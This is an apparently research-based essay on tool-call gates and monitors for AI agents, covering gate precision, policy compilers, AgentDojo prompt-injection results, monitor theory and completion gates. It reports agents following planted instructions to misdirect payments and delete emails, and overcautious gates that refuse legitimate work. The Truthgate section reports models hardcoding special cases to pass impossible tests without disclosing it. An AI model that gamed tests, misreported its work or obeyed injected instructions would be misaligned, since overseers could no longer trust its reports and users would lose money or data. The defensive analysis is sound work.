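A gate enforces the condition its author coded, which may differ from what the written rule meant. Average results across a set of gates can hide such mistakes. Reddy and colleagues checked the refusals of each of their handwritten airline gates separately and found that one gate had produced nearly all of the improvement, and that another gate's refusals were usually wrong.

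### The record of each handwritten gate

Gate precision is the share of a gate's refusals that were warranted:

precision = warranted refusals / all refusals.

To decide which refusals were warranted, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, the sequence of actions that completes the task correctly. They counted a refusal as warranted if the reference solution doesn't make the blocked change, and as a false block if it does. They pooled refusals from several runs and included a fifth gate, on basic economy tickets, that wasn't among the four they tested on the full benchmark.

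They also removed one gate at a time from the five and measured how the agent's success rate changed.

| Gate | Refusals | Warranted | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

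The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and two bad ones. Reddy and colleagues don't identify the mistake, but the rule combines a membership tier, a cabin class and a price, so there are many ways to get it wrong. Because the gate is deterministic, it repeats the mistake on every similar request.

Removing the cancellation gate was the only change that lowered success. The other four differences are too small to show that those gates did harm, since success also moved by five points on tasks where no gate fired. They do show that a precise gate doesn't necessarily raise the score. The passenger-count gate made no false blocks, but an agent that can't change the number of passengers may still fail the task for another reason.

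Nine correct refusals out of nine are also weak evidence of precision. If 28% of a gate's refusals were false blocks, it would still get all nine right about 5% of the time. For 161 correct refusals out of 161, a false-block rate of about 2% would give the same chance. Both calculations assume independent refusals, but these refusals came from repeated runs of the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

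The reference solution is also an imperfect standard. It contains only what the agent should do for this customer, not everything the policy allows, so refusing a permitted but unhelpful change counts as warranted. For the read-before-write gate, a correct refusal can count as a false block. This happens when the agent tries to change a booking before reading it and the reference solution makes the same change after reading it. Some of the gate's 20 false blocks may therefore have required only one extra lookup from the agent.

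### From a sentence to a rule

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time for every policy, so Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to compile them. It has four passes, and the retail policy's instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation illustrates each one.

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from. The authentication sentence becomes one clause.
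2. **Extract.** A language model chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to block while it holds. For this clause it chose "user has not been authenticated" and named every tool.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks the candidate rule against the tools' published descriptions and two tables that people prepare in advance. One table lists the tools that can clear each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads.
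4. **Materialise.** Ordinary code writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

The candidate authentication gate blocked even the two lookups that authenticate a customer, so no conversation at the retail desk could have got past its first step.

The resolve pass finds this kind of deadlock by comparing two sets. If T is the set of tools a rule blocks and E is the set of tools that can clear its condition, the repaired rule blocks

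T \ E,

which means every tool in T that isn't in E. Here that leaves ten tools and frees the two lookups.

The extract pass runs five times, because the model's output varies even at its most predictable setting. The compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of those runs produced. Before that vote, the resolve pass found these defects:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
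| It requires the customer's approval for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool on this desk can ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Defective candidates** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

One of the rules that no tool could satisfy required authentication on the airline desk, which has no authentication tool. Another candidate rule would have made the agent ask for approval before checking a flight's status. No candidate named a tool that didn't exist, so a check for invented tool names would have caught none of these defects.

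The table combines five extraction runs, so it can count the same mistake up to five times. For example, five airline candidates attached the insurance clause to the tool for changing flights. The defect rates of 37% and 13% therefore describe the model's raw output, not the share of policy sentences it extracted incorrectly. After repairs, voting and merging duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

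Yu and colleagues also drew a new set of candidates and compiled them with the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't work. With the checks on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could work. The output of a larger commercial model also needed checking. Six of its 91 airline candidates read an argument the tool didn't have, and one of its finished rules would have permanently blocked all 14 airline tools.

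Once checked, the compiled rules did at least as well as handwritten ones. The agent completed 47.6% of its airline runs with the compiled rules, 42.8% with 16 handwritten rules and 46.4% with the larger model's rules. Only the difference between the compiled and handwritten rules is statistically significant, and it can't be distinguished from noise when the agent has to succeed on several runs of the same task.

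### Working rules with the wrong meaning

The resolve pass checks whether a rule can function, which is much easier than checking whether it is right. The airline policy states that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and the compiler turned this into a block on the flight-update tool for every basic economy ticket. But the agent uses the same tool for cabin upgrades, which the policy allows on basic economy tickets if the flights stay the same, so the block also stops permitted upgrades. The rule passed every check because it names a real tool and reads an argument that exists.

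Comparing the compiled rules with handwritten ones didn't reveal the mistake either, because both contained the same misreading. When Yu and colleagues replayed old airline transcripts, their independent handwritten rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled gate's refusals, giving an apparent precision of 100%.

The mistake was found when a model judge, given the full policy and conversation, reviewed 109 refusals from both desks. All came from runs that the ungated agent had completed successfully. The judge considered 57 of the blocked calls permissible. Of these, 48 depended on whether one "yes" covers several changes, and in six the transcript showed that the gate had correctly blocked the call. The remaining three were cabin upgrades that the gate had wrongly blocked, and the researchers then found a fourth.

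Precision also doesn't count the calls a gate should have refused but didn't. The compiled airline rules caught 228 of the 234 calls that the handwritten rules would have refused, but the retail rules caught only 153 of 190. Most of the difference comes from clauses the compiler never turned into rules, such as those limiting where a refund may go. The agent gets no warning that these clauses aren't enforced.

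A rule can be present and still do nothing. In AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, one compiled condition was meant to check whether the user knew the recipient of a message. It read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is called `recipients`, so the condition never became true and the gate allowed every email. On the office tasks, five of the gate's six links between a rule and a tool were inactive in this way, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the gate and 7.3% without it. A gate like this never causes a false block, so customers won't complain about it. Yu and colleagues' compiler now compares the argument names and uses a broader condition when they don't match.

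### Replaying old conversations

The replay test looks for rules that function but block too much. It runs the compiled gate over recorded conversations in which an ungated agent completed the task, without calling a model. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, it computes

refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused / all calls to that tool.

Most calls in successful runs were probably legitimate, so a good rule should refuse few of them. The test flags a pairing when the refusal rate for these calls reaches 90%.

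Its one success involved a telecom policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler had produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. When replayed over the recorded conversations, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Those requests appeared in about half of successful telecom runs, so the rule would have obstructed much of the desk's ordinary work.

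The same condition made sense for the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The compiler's mistake was therefore to attach the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would also have removed a useful protection.

The test flagged nothing on the airline and retail desks, so it missed the misread cabin rule, which was among those it replayed. Its 90% threshold is just below the refusal rate of the one defect it was designed to catch, and a rule that wrongly refuses a smaller share of calls will pass. The highest refusal rates were 83% for airline bookings and 32% for retail cancellations, mostly because the ungated agent had made several changes after a single "yes". The test could not assess the rule on the airline's compensation certificates because no successful run had issued one. It also can't detect a rule that blocks too little,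 since a rule that never fires has a refusal rate of zero.

The resolve pass compares rules with one another and flags any that require contradictory states for the same tool. But it checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other's remedies. Suppose a software team has one rule against deploying a build to staging before it passes a security scan, and another against scanning a build before it is in staging. Each rule is sensible and leaves its own remedy available, but together they block both steps forever. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with this fault from their own list of conditions, and the gate loaded them without a warning.

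A team can check a whole rule file for such loops. It first lists the tools that no rule blocks at the start, then keeps adding tools whose conditions the user or the listed tools can satisfy, until no more qualify. The agent can never use a tool left off the final list.

### The price in refused work

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page of rules for each of its four task groups and compiled them. The agent was Gemma 4 26B. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

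| Tasks | Attack success | Benign utility | Change in utility (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | −5.0 points (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | −8.3 points (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | −22.5 points (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | −76.2 points (−90.5 to −57.1) |

The gate made the agent nearly useless on the Slack tasks, which involve a workplace chat service. A typical request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team, which requires the agent to open a link it found in a message. An attacker's instruction also makes the agent act on something it found in a message. The compiled rules allow only links and recipients that the user named, so they block the colleague's article as well as the attacker's page.

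Repairing the mismatched argument names made this loss of ordinary work much larger. Before the repair, attacks got through on 15 of 105 Slack tests, and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. Afterwards no attack got through, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks. While the rules were inactive, ordinary work had been getting through along with the attacks. The problem here was in the written rule itself, and it became visible when the rule was translated faithfully.

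The banking loss is much less certain. Over 48 ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 34 times with the gate and 38 times without it. The gate refused only three calls in those runs. Two were payments of the genuine bill whose account number appears only in a file, and the third was a refund the agent had addressed to the wrong account. Part of the loss therefore came from runs in which the gate refused nothing. However, Yu and colleagues had already revised the banking policy because its first version, which demanded a separate confirmation, reduced success on ordinary tasks too much. A policy not tuned to the tasks might cause a larger loss.

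### Permissions derived from each task

The Slack rules fail because one fixed policy has to cover every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a new set of permissions for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks every call against the current permissions and blocks any call they don't cover.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the posting permission to that recipient. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model treats this as part of the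 task, it will propose permission to send email.

To catch that proposal, Progent compares the old permissions P with the proposed ones P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. The change is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that every call the new permissions allow was already allowed. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but an expansion needs approval from a person or a preset rule. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes the comparison. The model can therefore be wrong about what the task needs without silently giving the agent more power.

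Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with gpt-4o, even when it approved every expansion of permissions automatically. When a person reviewed the initial permissions and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. An earlier version of the paper reported that ordinary task success fell by about three points.

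Progent did less well when other researchers ran it. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests with the smaller Gemma model, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time and benign utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Their own gate, NOMOS, kept utility at 70.8%, though with 16 tasks the difference between the two systems could be due to chance. Most of the successful attacks came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the account to pay, so permissions derived from them can't separate the real account from the attacker's. NOMOS stopped these attacks because its written policy limits payments to known recipients, but the same rule made it refuse to pay one genuine bill.

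Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *ActGov* that how much Progent reduced benign utility depended heavily on the model. On AgentDojo, benign utility fell from 87.8% to 81.6% with DeepSeek-v4-pro, but from 65.3% to 38.8% with GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's fell much further, from 76.7% to 21.7%, on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose ordinary tasks often require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Both groups were testing a rival to their own system and may not have chosen the settings the rival's developers would have. Still, the pattern fits the Slack result, where defences also reduced utility most when legitimate work depended on what the agent read.

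### What a proof can establish

Some researchers use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write a Python function for the policy along with a contract of preconditions and postconditions. After the function passes a set of generated tests, a verifier tries to prove

{precondition} program {postcondition}.

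A successful proof means that if the precondition holds when the program starts, the postcondition will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises the code.

A proof like this covers every possible input, so it rules out some mistakes that tests could miss. But it shows only that the code satisfies the contract, not that the contract captures the sentence it came from. A verifier could prove that the airline gate blocks every flight update on a basic economy ticket, and the gate would still be wrong about cabin upgrades. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the user to check the contract. If no user is available, their system picks the most plausible reading of an ambiguous request.

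VeriGuard blocked some permitted actions despite its proofs. In a test of access rules for web agents, its precision was between 91% and 95%, depending on the model, so roughly one refusal in 11 to 20 was unwarranted. In a test of access to hospital databases, it made no errors. The web agent errors may come from the model that reads the agent's data at run time and fills in the function's arguments, since the proof doesn't cover that step. When the researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification, so that experiment can't measure how much security the proofs contributed.

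Zhang and colleagues use a solver on the whole set of rules before deployment. Let r be the facts about a proposed call, v the gate's decision, P the rules and S a safety requirement. The solver looks for a combination in which

P(r, v) is true and S(r, v) is false.

Any such combination is a gap in the rules, and a model then revises them. This can find conflicts that checking each rule alone would miss, but people still have to choose the safety requirements. A model also supplies some of the facts at run time, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

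Other systems apply the same tools at different points. *Soteria* (2026) describes checking the agent's whole plan before any step runs, including proving that the plan can't get stuck halfway. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Winston, Winston and Just that turns a policy into constraints with some human guidance, then has a solver check every call. ToolGuard's Python checks blocked many legitimate airline changes in the PolicyGuard experiments. Yu and colleagues explain that ToolGuard tests its code on examples that a model wrote from the policy. If the model misreads the policy, its examples can contain the same mistake as the code.

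### Auditing and retiring gates

These failures suggest a routine for any team that runs gates, whether people or a compiler wrote them:

1. Store the original policy sentence with each rule. Have someone who didn't write the rule describe a call it should block and a similar call it should allow, then try both. For the basic economy rule, the pair would be a change of flight and a cabin upgrade.
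2. Check that every argument a rule reads exists in the tool, that no rule blocks its own remedy, and that the rules together leave every needed tool reachable.
3. Replay recorded conversations. Read a sample of the refusals from successful runs, even when the refusal rate is well below 90%.
4. After deployment, log every refusal with the arguments, the facts the gate used and what the agent did next. Review a sample for each gate separately, and compare it with the policy rather than with another set of rules.
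5. Search the calls that went through for breaches as well, because refusals can't reveal a rule that never fires.
6. Repeat the audit when the policy, the tools, the model or the kind of work changes.

The last step matters even for rules that have worked well. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, DeepSeek completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules built for AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, so a team that monitored only attacks would have seen no problem with the gate.

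Low precision isn't always a reason to remove a gate. Let p be its precision, H the harm that a warranted refusal prevents and B the harm that a false block causes. The gate does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

With two warranted refusals and 40 false blocks, the baggage gate is worth keeping only if allowing a bad baggage change does more than 20 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. A mispriced suitcase seems unlikely to do that much harm, but a deleted database easily could. A team can also reduce B by having the gate send changes to a person for approval instead of refusing them, provided the requests are rare enough for someone to read.

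A gate that never refuses anything may be broken, or the agent may not have tried the forbidden action yet. The team can find out which by attempting a forbidden call on a test copy of the system. If the gate blocks the call and the action is irreversible, the lack of refusals is no reason to remove the gate, since it takes almost no resources to run.

The best reason to retire a working gate is that the tool now enforces the rule itself. Before deleting the gate, the team can switch it off in the test copy and repeat the forbidden calls to confirm that the tool rejects them. The team should keep those calls as permanent tests, because a later version of the tool could drop the check.

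## Which failures remain when the gates work

Even when each gate blocks exactly the calls its rule forbids, the agent can still fail to do something it is required to do, or do harm through steps that no rule forbids. Part of the reason is mathematical, and computer scientists worked it out long before language-model agents existed.

### Safety and liveness

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that check a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and which step comes next, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

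To state this exactly, let σ be a run, meaning the whole sequence of steps, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it,

there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also breaks it.

A safety property is broken at a definite step, and nothing that follows can repair the breach. The airline's ban on cancelling a partly flown trip is a safety property. The agent breaks it by making the cancellation call, so a gate can prevent the breach by refusing that call.

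"Notify every customer whose booking you cancel" is a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen. Formally, every finite run has at least one continuation that satisfies it. However long a customer has gone uninformed, the agent could still send the message in its next step. A monitor therefore can't establish at any point during the run that the agent has broken the rule, and stopping the run would only prevent the agent from sending the message.

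Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service. But if the seller stops acting, the monitor has nothing to block, and the customer doesn't get the service they paid for.

Any rule that a monitor can enforce must permit a run in which nothing happens, so an agent can follow every such rule by doing nothing. With the NOMOS gate, Llama 3.3 came close to doing this.

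Gates also can't enforce some safety properties. "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. A gate can enforce a rule allowing at most ten tool calls before answering by refusing the eleventh, though the complaint may still go unanswered. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds the limits of monitors into its theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An airline's gate can only observe the clock and the customer's messages.

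Other rules can't be checked in any single run. An airline might require its agent to offer the same compensation for the same delay, whatever the customer's name. A monitor can't detect a breach from one conversation, because that depends on what the agent would have offered somebody else. Schneider makes the same point about checking whether a secret value influenced an output. For such rules, a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. For example, the airline could use a fixed compensation table, but then the agent couldn't make exceptions for customers who deserved them.

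### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or end the run. The hooks in Claude Code instead cancel one call and let the agent try something else. Schneider considered this option too and found that adding it doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on the program's behalf. Such a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, can report to the program that an action has succeeded, hold the action back, and carry it out later if the rest of the sequence turns out to be acceptable. Database transactions use the same idea to ensure that either all of a group of changes take effect or none do.

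For the airline's duty to notify, an edit automaton could work like this:

1. The agent proposes to cancel a reservation. The monitor stores the call and reports success, but the database doesn't change.
2. The agent proposes a message that tells the customer about the cancellation.
3. The monitor carries out the cancellation and sends the message.
4. If the message never comes, the monitor discards the stored cancellation, and the customer still has a booking.

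Ligatti and colleagues use a similar example, in which a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the program performs the audit. If it never does, none of its actions are visible from outside.

They call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. For a run that never ends,

the run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid.

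A valid run keeps returning to a point where everything so far is valid, and each time the monitor can release what it has stored. All safety properties and some liveness properties meet this condition.

A monitor may be unable to enforce the duty to notify if one agent serves several customers at once. Suppose the agent cancels A's booking, cancels B's, notifies A, cancels C's, notifies B, and continues in this way. Every customer is eventually notified, but at least one is always still waiting. A monitor that held the cancellations until every affected customer had been notified would hold them forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a program that must eventually release every resource it acquires. An edit automaton can enforce that rule for one resource, but not in general for two or more. An airline can avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate run.

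A monitor also can't simulate an action whose result comes from outside. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, the agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue, so the monitor has to send the email and can't take it back once the agent has acted on the reply. A monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have, either. The airline can delay a cancellation in its own database, but it might lose the seat if it delays a booking with another carrier.

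### Turning a duty into a condition for finishing

Most agent harnesses don't pretend that calls have succeeded. They use a completion gate, which replaces "must eventually notify the customer" with "may not finish before notifying the customer":

```text
on_finish(run):
    for booking in run.cancelled:
        if booking not in run.notified:
            return continue_with("Notify the customer: " + booking)
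    return allow_finish
```

The new rule is a safety property, because software can block the agent from finishing. It catches the most common lapse, in which the agent forgets the message and reports that it is done. An agent can forget without any pressure from a user. When Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on WorkBench's cooperative office tasks, the violation they observed was an omission.

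But the new rule is weaker than the original duty. Suppose the agent cancels a reservation and then loses its connection to the model, or uses up its budget looping after a refusal. It never proposes to finish, so the completion gate has nothing to refuse. The customer arrives at the airport without a booking or a warning, even though every gate worked correctly.

Changing the order doesn't solve this. If the agent has to notify the customer before it cancels, and the run stops between the two steps, the customer has been told about a cancellation that didn't happen. The airline needs a record of the unsent notice that survives the run. Its cancellation tool could save that record in the same database transaction as the cancellation, and a separate program could send any notices it finds. That program can also fail, but the airline can monitor and restart it without reconstructing what the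 agent was doing.

### Rules about meaning and quality

A gate can't check from the system's state whether an agent's summary of an experiment is fair. It can require at least 200 words and a section on limitations, but the agent can meet both conditions and still leave out the result that matters.

Developers often handle such a rule by checking something related that software can measure, but the check can differ greatly from the rule. In one case from Yu and colleagues' office tests, the policy let the agent delete only files that the user had named, and the gate checked whether the file's number appeared in the user's request. The user had asked the agent to delete file 11, in a request that also contained a numbered list. The gate blocked that deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the list included the number 1.

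The gate's list of request verbs failed in a similar way. When a user asked the agent to "add an event", the gate refused because the phrase contains none of the listed verbs. A developer can add verbs and exclude list numbers to fix these cases, but the gate will still be comparing characters, and the written rule depends on what the user meant.

A gate also covers only the actions that the harness routes through it.

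### Artifacts without the work behind them

A completion gate that requires passing tests assumes that an agent can pass them only by solving the problem. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested this assumption on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that alters the visible tests so that they contradict the written specification. Any program that passes therefore violates the specification, so nobody has to judge whether a passing program is an honest solution.

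The agents could read and edit the tests, run commands and submit up to three times. This table shows how often each model passed:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

Half of the tasks for each model contained two tests that contradicted each other, and no model passed any of those. Sonnet passed 43% of the other half, where a single test had a wrong expected answer. Each time it passed, it had added a special case to its program that returned the wrong answer for that one input. It never left an edited test behind, so a gate that protected the test files would have detected nothing wrong.

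The special cases usually came early. Ghosh collected 55, including some from runs in which the prompt mentioned monitoring, and the median came at the agent's fourth turn. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before it had run any tests. The number of earlier failed test runs didn't help predict which agents would write a special case. A gate triggered by repeated test failures would therefore have missed many of them.

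Ghosh compared two ways to detect the special cases. Fixed rules, which looked for changed test files, network access and test values copied into the program, caught 27 of the 55. A model judge caught all 55. Each method flagged five of 202 honest runs, though the five flagged by the judge did contain something odd, such as code written to fit a faulty test in the original benchmark. This is the clearest evidence here that using a judge alongside a required artifact can help, because recognising a special case requires understanding why a line of code is there.

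The judge also caught all 55 when it saw only the agent's final report, because the agents admitted what they had done when asked. Ghosh had to add that question because a session normally ended as soon as a submission passed. Without it, Sonnet and Opus disclosed none of their 52 special cases, but they mostly wrote no text for the user, so this looks more like an omission than a false account. A team can easily add the same question to its completion gate, though a model that was trying to deceive might answer it differently.

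A sentence in the prompt worked better than the fixed rules. On 60 tasks with one wrong test, Sonnet passed 22 with the ordinary prompt. Ghosh added one sentence at a time and ran the same tasks again:

| Added to the prompt | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
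| Do not special-case the tests | 1 of 60 |

Success on the unaltered tasks stayed the same. Here the instruction covered a failure that the test requirement couldn't detect, so the two work best together.

These rates show what can happen when a completion gate demands something impossible, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where tests that nobody can honestly pass are rare. An earlier pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, suggests that agents need an acceptable way to report failure. When the prompt barred the model from editing the tests and told it to say so if they couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without the instruction to report failure, it declared the work done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem each time. A gate can offer a similar option by recording work as "unfinished" and letting the agent stop.

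On tasks that agents can solve, researchers can compare the tests an agent sees with others it doesn't. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for 30 programming projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. If the trend is smooth, doubling the code adds about eight points:

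28 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 8.4.

*SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, or satisfying the test while missing its purpose. Some of the gap may be honest failure, since getting features to work together is harder than building each one. In both cases the visible tests pass and the product doesn't work, so the difference hardly matters for a completion gate.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems rather than derive them. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more gaming of tests on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Newer Anthropic reasoning models did less of it, but the study couldn't rule out that the behaviour had only moved to harder tasks. Ghosh's results show no simple trend with model size, since the mid-sized Sonnet cheated far more than the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus.

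A gate can make an empty artifact harder to produce by running tests that the agent has never seen. The team then has to limit what the refusal message reveals. If each refusal prints the failing input and the expected answer, the agent will eventually see every hidden test and can write a special case for each.

All four studies measure coding. Carter's evidence on invented research results is only testimony. He complains that his assistant does things differently each time and "lies about what it has or hasn't done", but he doesn't count how often. A results file written by the harness would expose invented numbers, but an agent could still run an experiment ten times and report only the run that worked without being caught, unless the harness also kept the other nine.

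### What happened with surgical checklists

Hospitals faced a similar problem when they began to require surgical checklists. Before the first incision, for example, the team has to confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The completed checklist is supposed to show that it did.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The study compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

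Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 procedures in the three months before each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

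| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Eight hospitals that joined a study | 101 hospitals in a province with a reporting mandate |
| Design | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit like the one Haynes and colleagues found, where deaths fell by nearly half. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

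One explanation is that teams in Ontario completed the form without doing the checks properly. In the first study, local research teams had trained the staff and followed the results, which may have changed how people worked as well as what they recorded. But Ontario's patients also started with a much lower risk of death, which left less room for improvement. Neither study had a control group, so other changes could have affected either result. Urbach and colleagues also used administrative records, which couldn't show what happened in the operating room. The comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence that people complete required artifacts without doing the work. It is still a good reason for a team that introduces a required artifact to measure the outcome it cares about, and not just how many artifacts it collects.

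### Permitted but wrong actions

A policy can allow an action that the user never wanted. In the AgentDojo banking tests, the NOMOS gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs (2.8%), the agent paid someone else the user had not asked it to pay.

The planted instruction told the agent to pay the attacker and include in the payment description the account number of someone the user had recently shared a pizza dinner with. In most of these eight runs, the agent sent the money to the dinner companion instead. The policy allowed the payment because the companion was in the transaction history. The payment also passed the gate's other rule, that the user must have requested the change, because the gate treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

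With Gemma as the agent, payments of this kind totalled only $710 over the eight runs. With Llama 3.3, 11 of 140 attacked runs ended in such payments, totalling $41,250. Of that, $40,000 was paid in a single run in which the user had only asked a question.

The benchmark counted all of these as failed attacks because no money reached the attacker. It also counted eight runs on the office tasks as failed attacks. In those runs, the gate stopped Llama from sending the user's data to the attacker but let it follow the planted instructions to delete 37 of the user's emails. A team that monitored only attack success would have seen no successful attacks in either case.

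A stricter gate could prevent many of the wrong payments. Yu and colleagues suggest a condition that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested it. The gate would have to handle vague requests such as "pay the bill, like last month".

Even a policy that closely matches the user's request may not be enough. On the travel tasks, the user asked Llama to send an email to an address, and a planted instruction led it to include the user's passport and credit card numbers. The policy banned sending such details only to addresses that the user hadn't named, so the email complied. The company could ban card numbers in all emails, but some customers need to send them to a hotel. To separate the two cases, a gate would need information about why this user was writing to this person.

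This kind of error can happen without an attacker. If a customer asks for the morning flight and the agent books the evening one, the booking may satisfy every rule on fares, passengers and payment. A confirmation gate reduces the risk because the customer sees the details before agreeing, but a customer in a hurry can still approve the wrong flight.

### Harm in the text itself

An agent can do some harm without calling a tool. One planted instruction in the travel tests tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which it can do just by writing the recommendation in its reply. With the NOMOS gate in place, Gemma did so in 4 of 20 attempts. These were four of the five attacks that still succeeded on the travel tasks.

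An airline agent could do similar damage without any attack. If it wrongly tells a customer that the policy doesn't allow a refund, the customer may give up a valid claim. The database doesn't change, so a later audit of tool calls will find nothing. Even a careful gate on cancellations wouldn't help, because the agent never proposed a cancellation.

A harness can use the edit automaton's method by treating the reply as an action and checking it before the customer sees it. The harness must hold back the whole reply, because the check comes too late if the customer reads the text as the model produces it. Software can compare a price or date in the held reply with the database, and it can block a reply that contains a card number. A model verifier or a person must judge whether an explanation of the refund policy is misleading, because that depends on its meaning.

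### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

A gate that looks at one call at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination. Reading a confidential file may be permitted, and so may sending a message, while a message sent after reading the file could leak its contents. Schneider uses this as his first example of a rule that a monitor with a memory can enforce. The monitor needs only two states:

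| State | Permitted steps | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | All | Reading a file moves to the other state |
| File read | All except sending | Nothing |

The rule is a safety property, since the first message after a file read permanently violates it. It is also so broad that it would stop an agent from reading a report and sending a colleague the summary she asked for. The same conflict made the NOMOS rules interfere so much with the Slack tasks. A narrower rule would cover only confidential files and outside recipients, and someone would have to label both.

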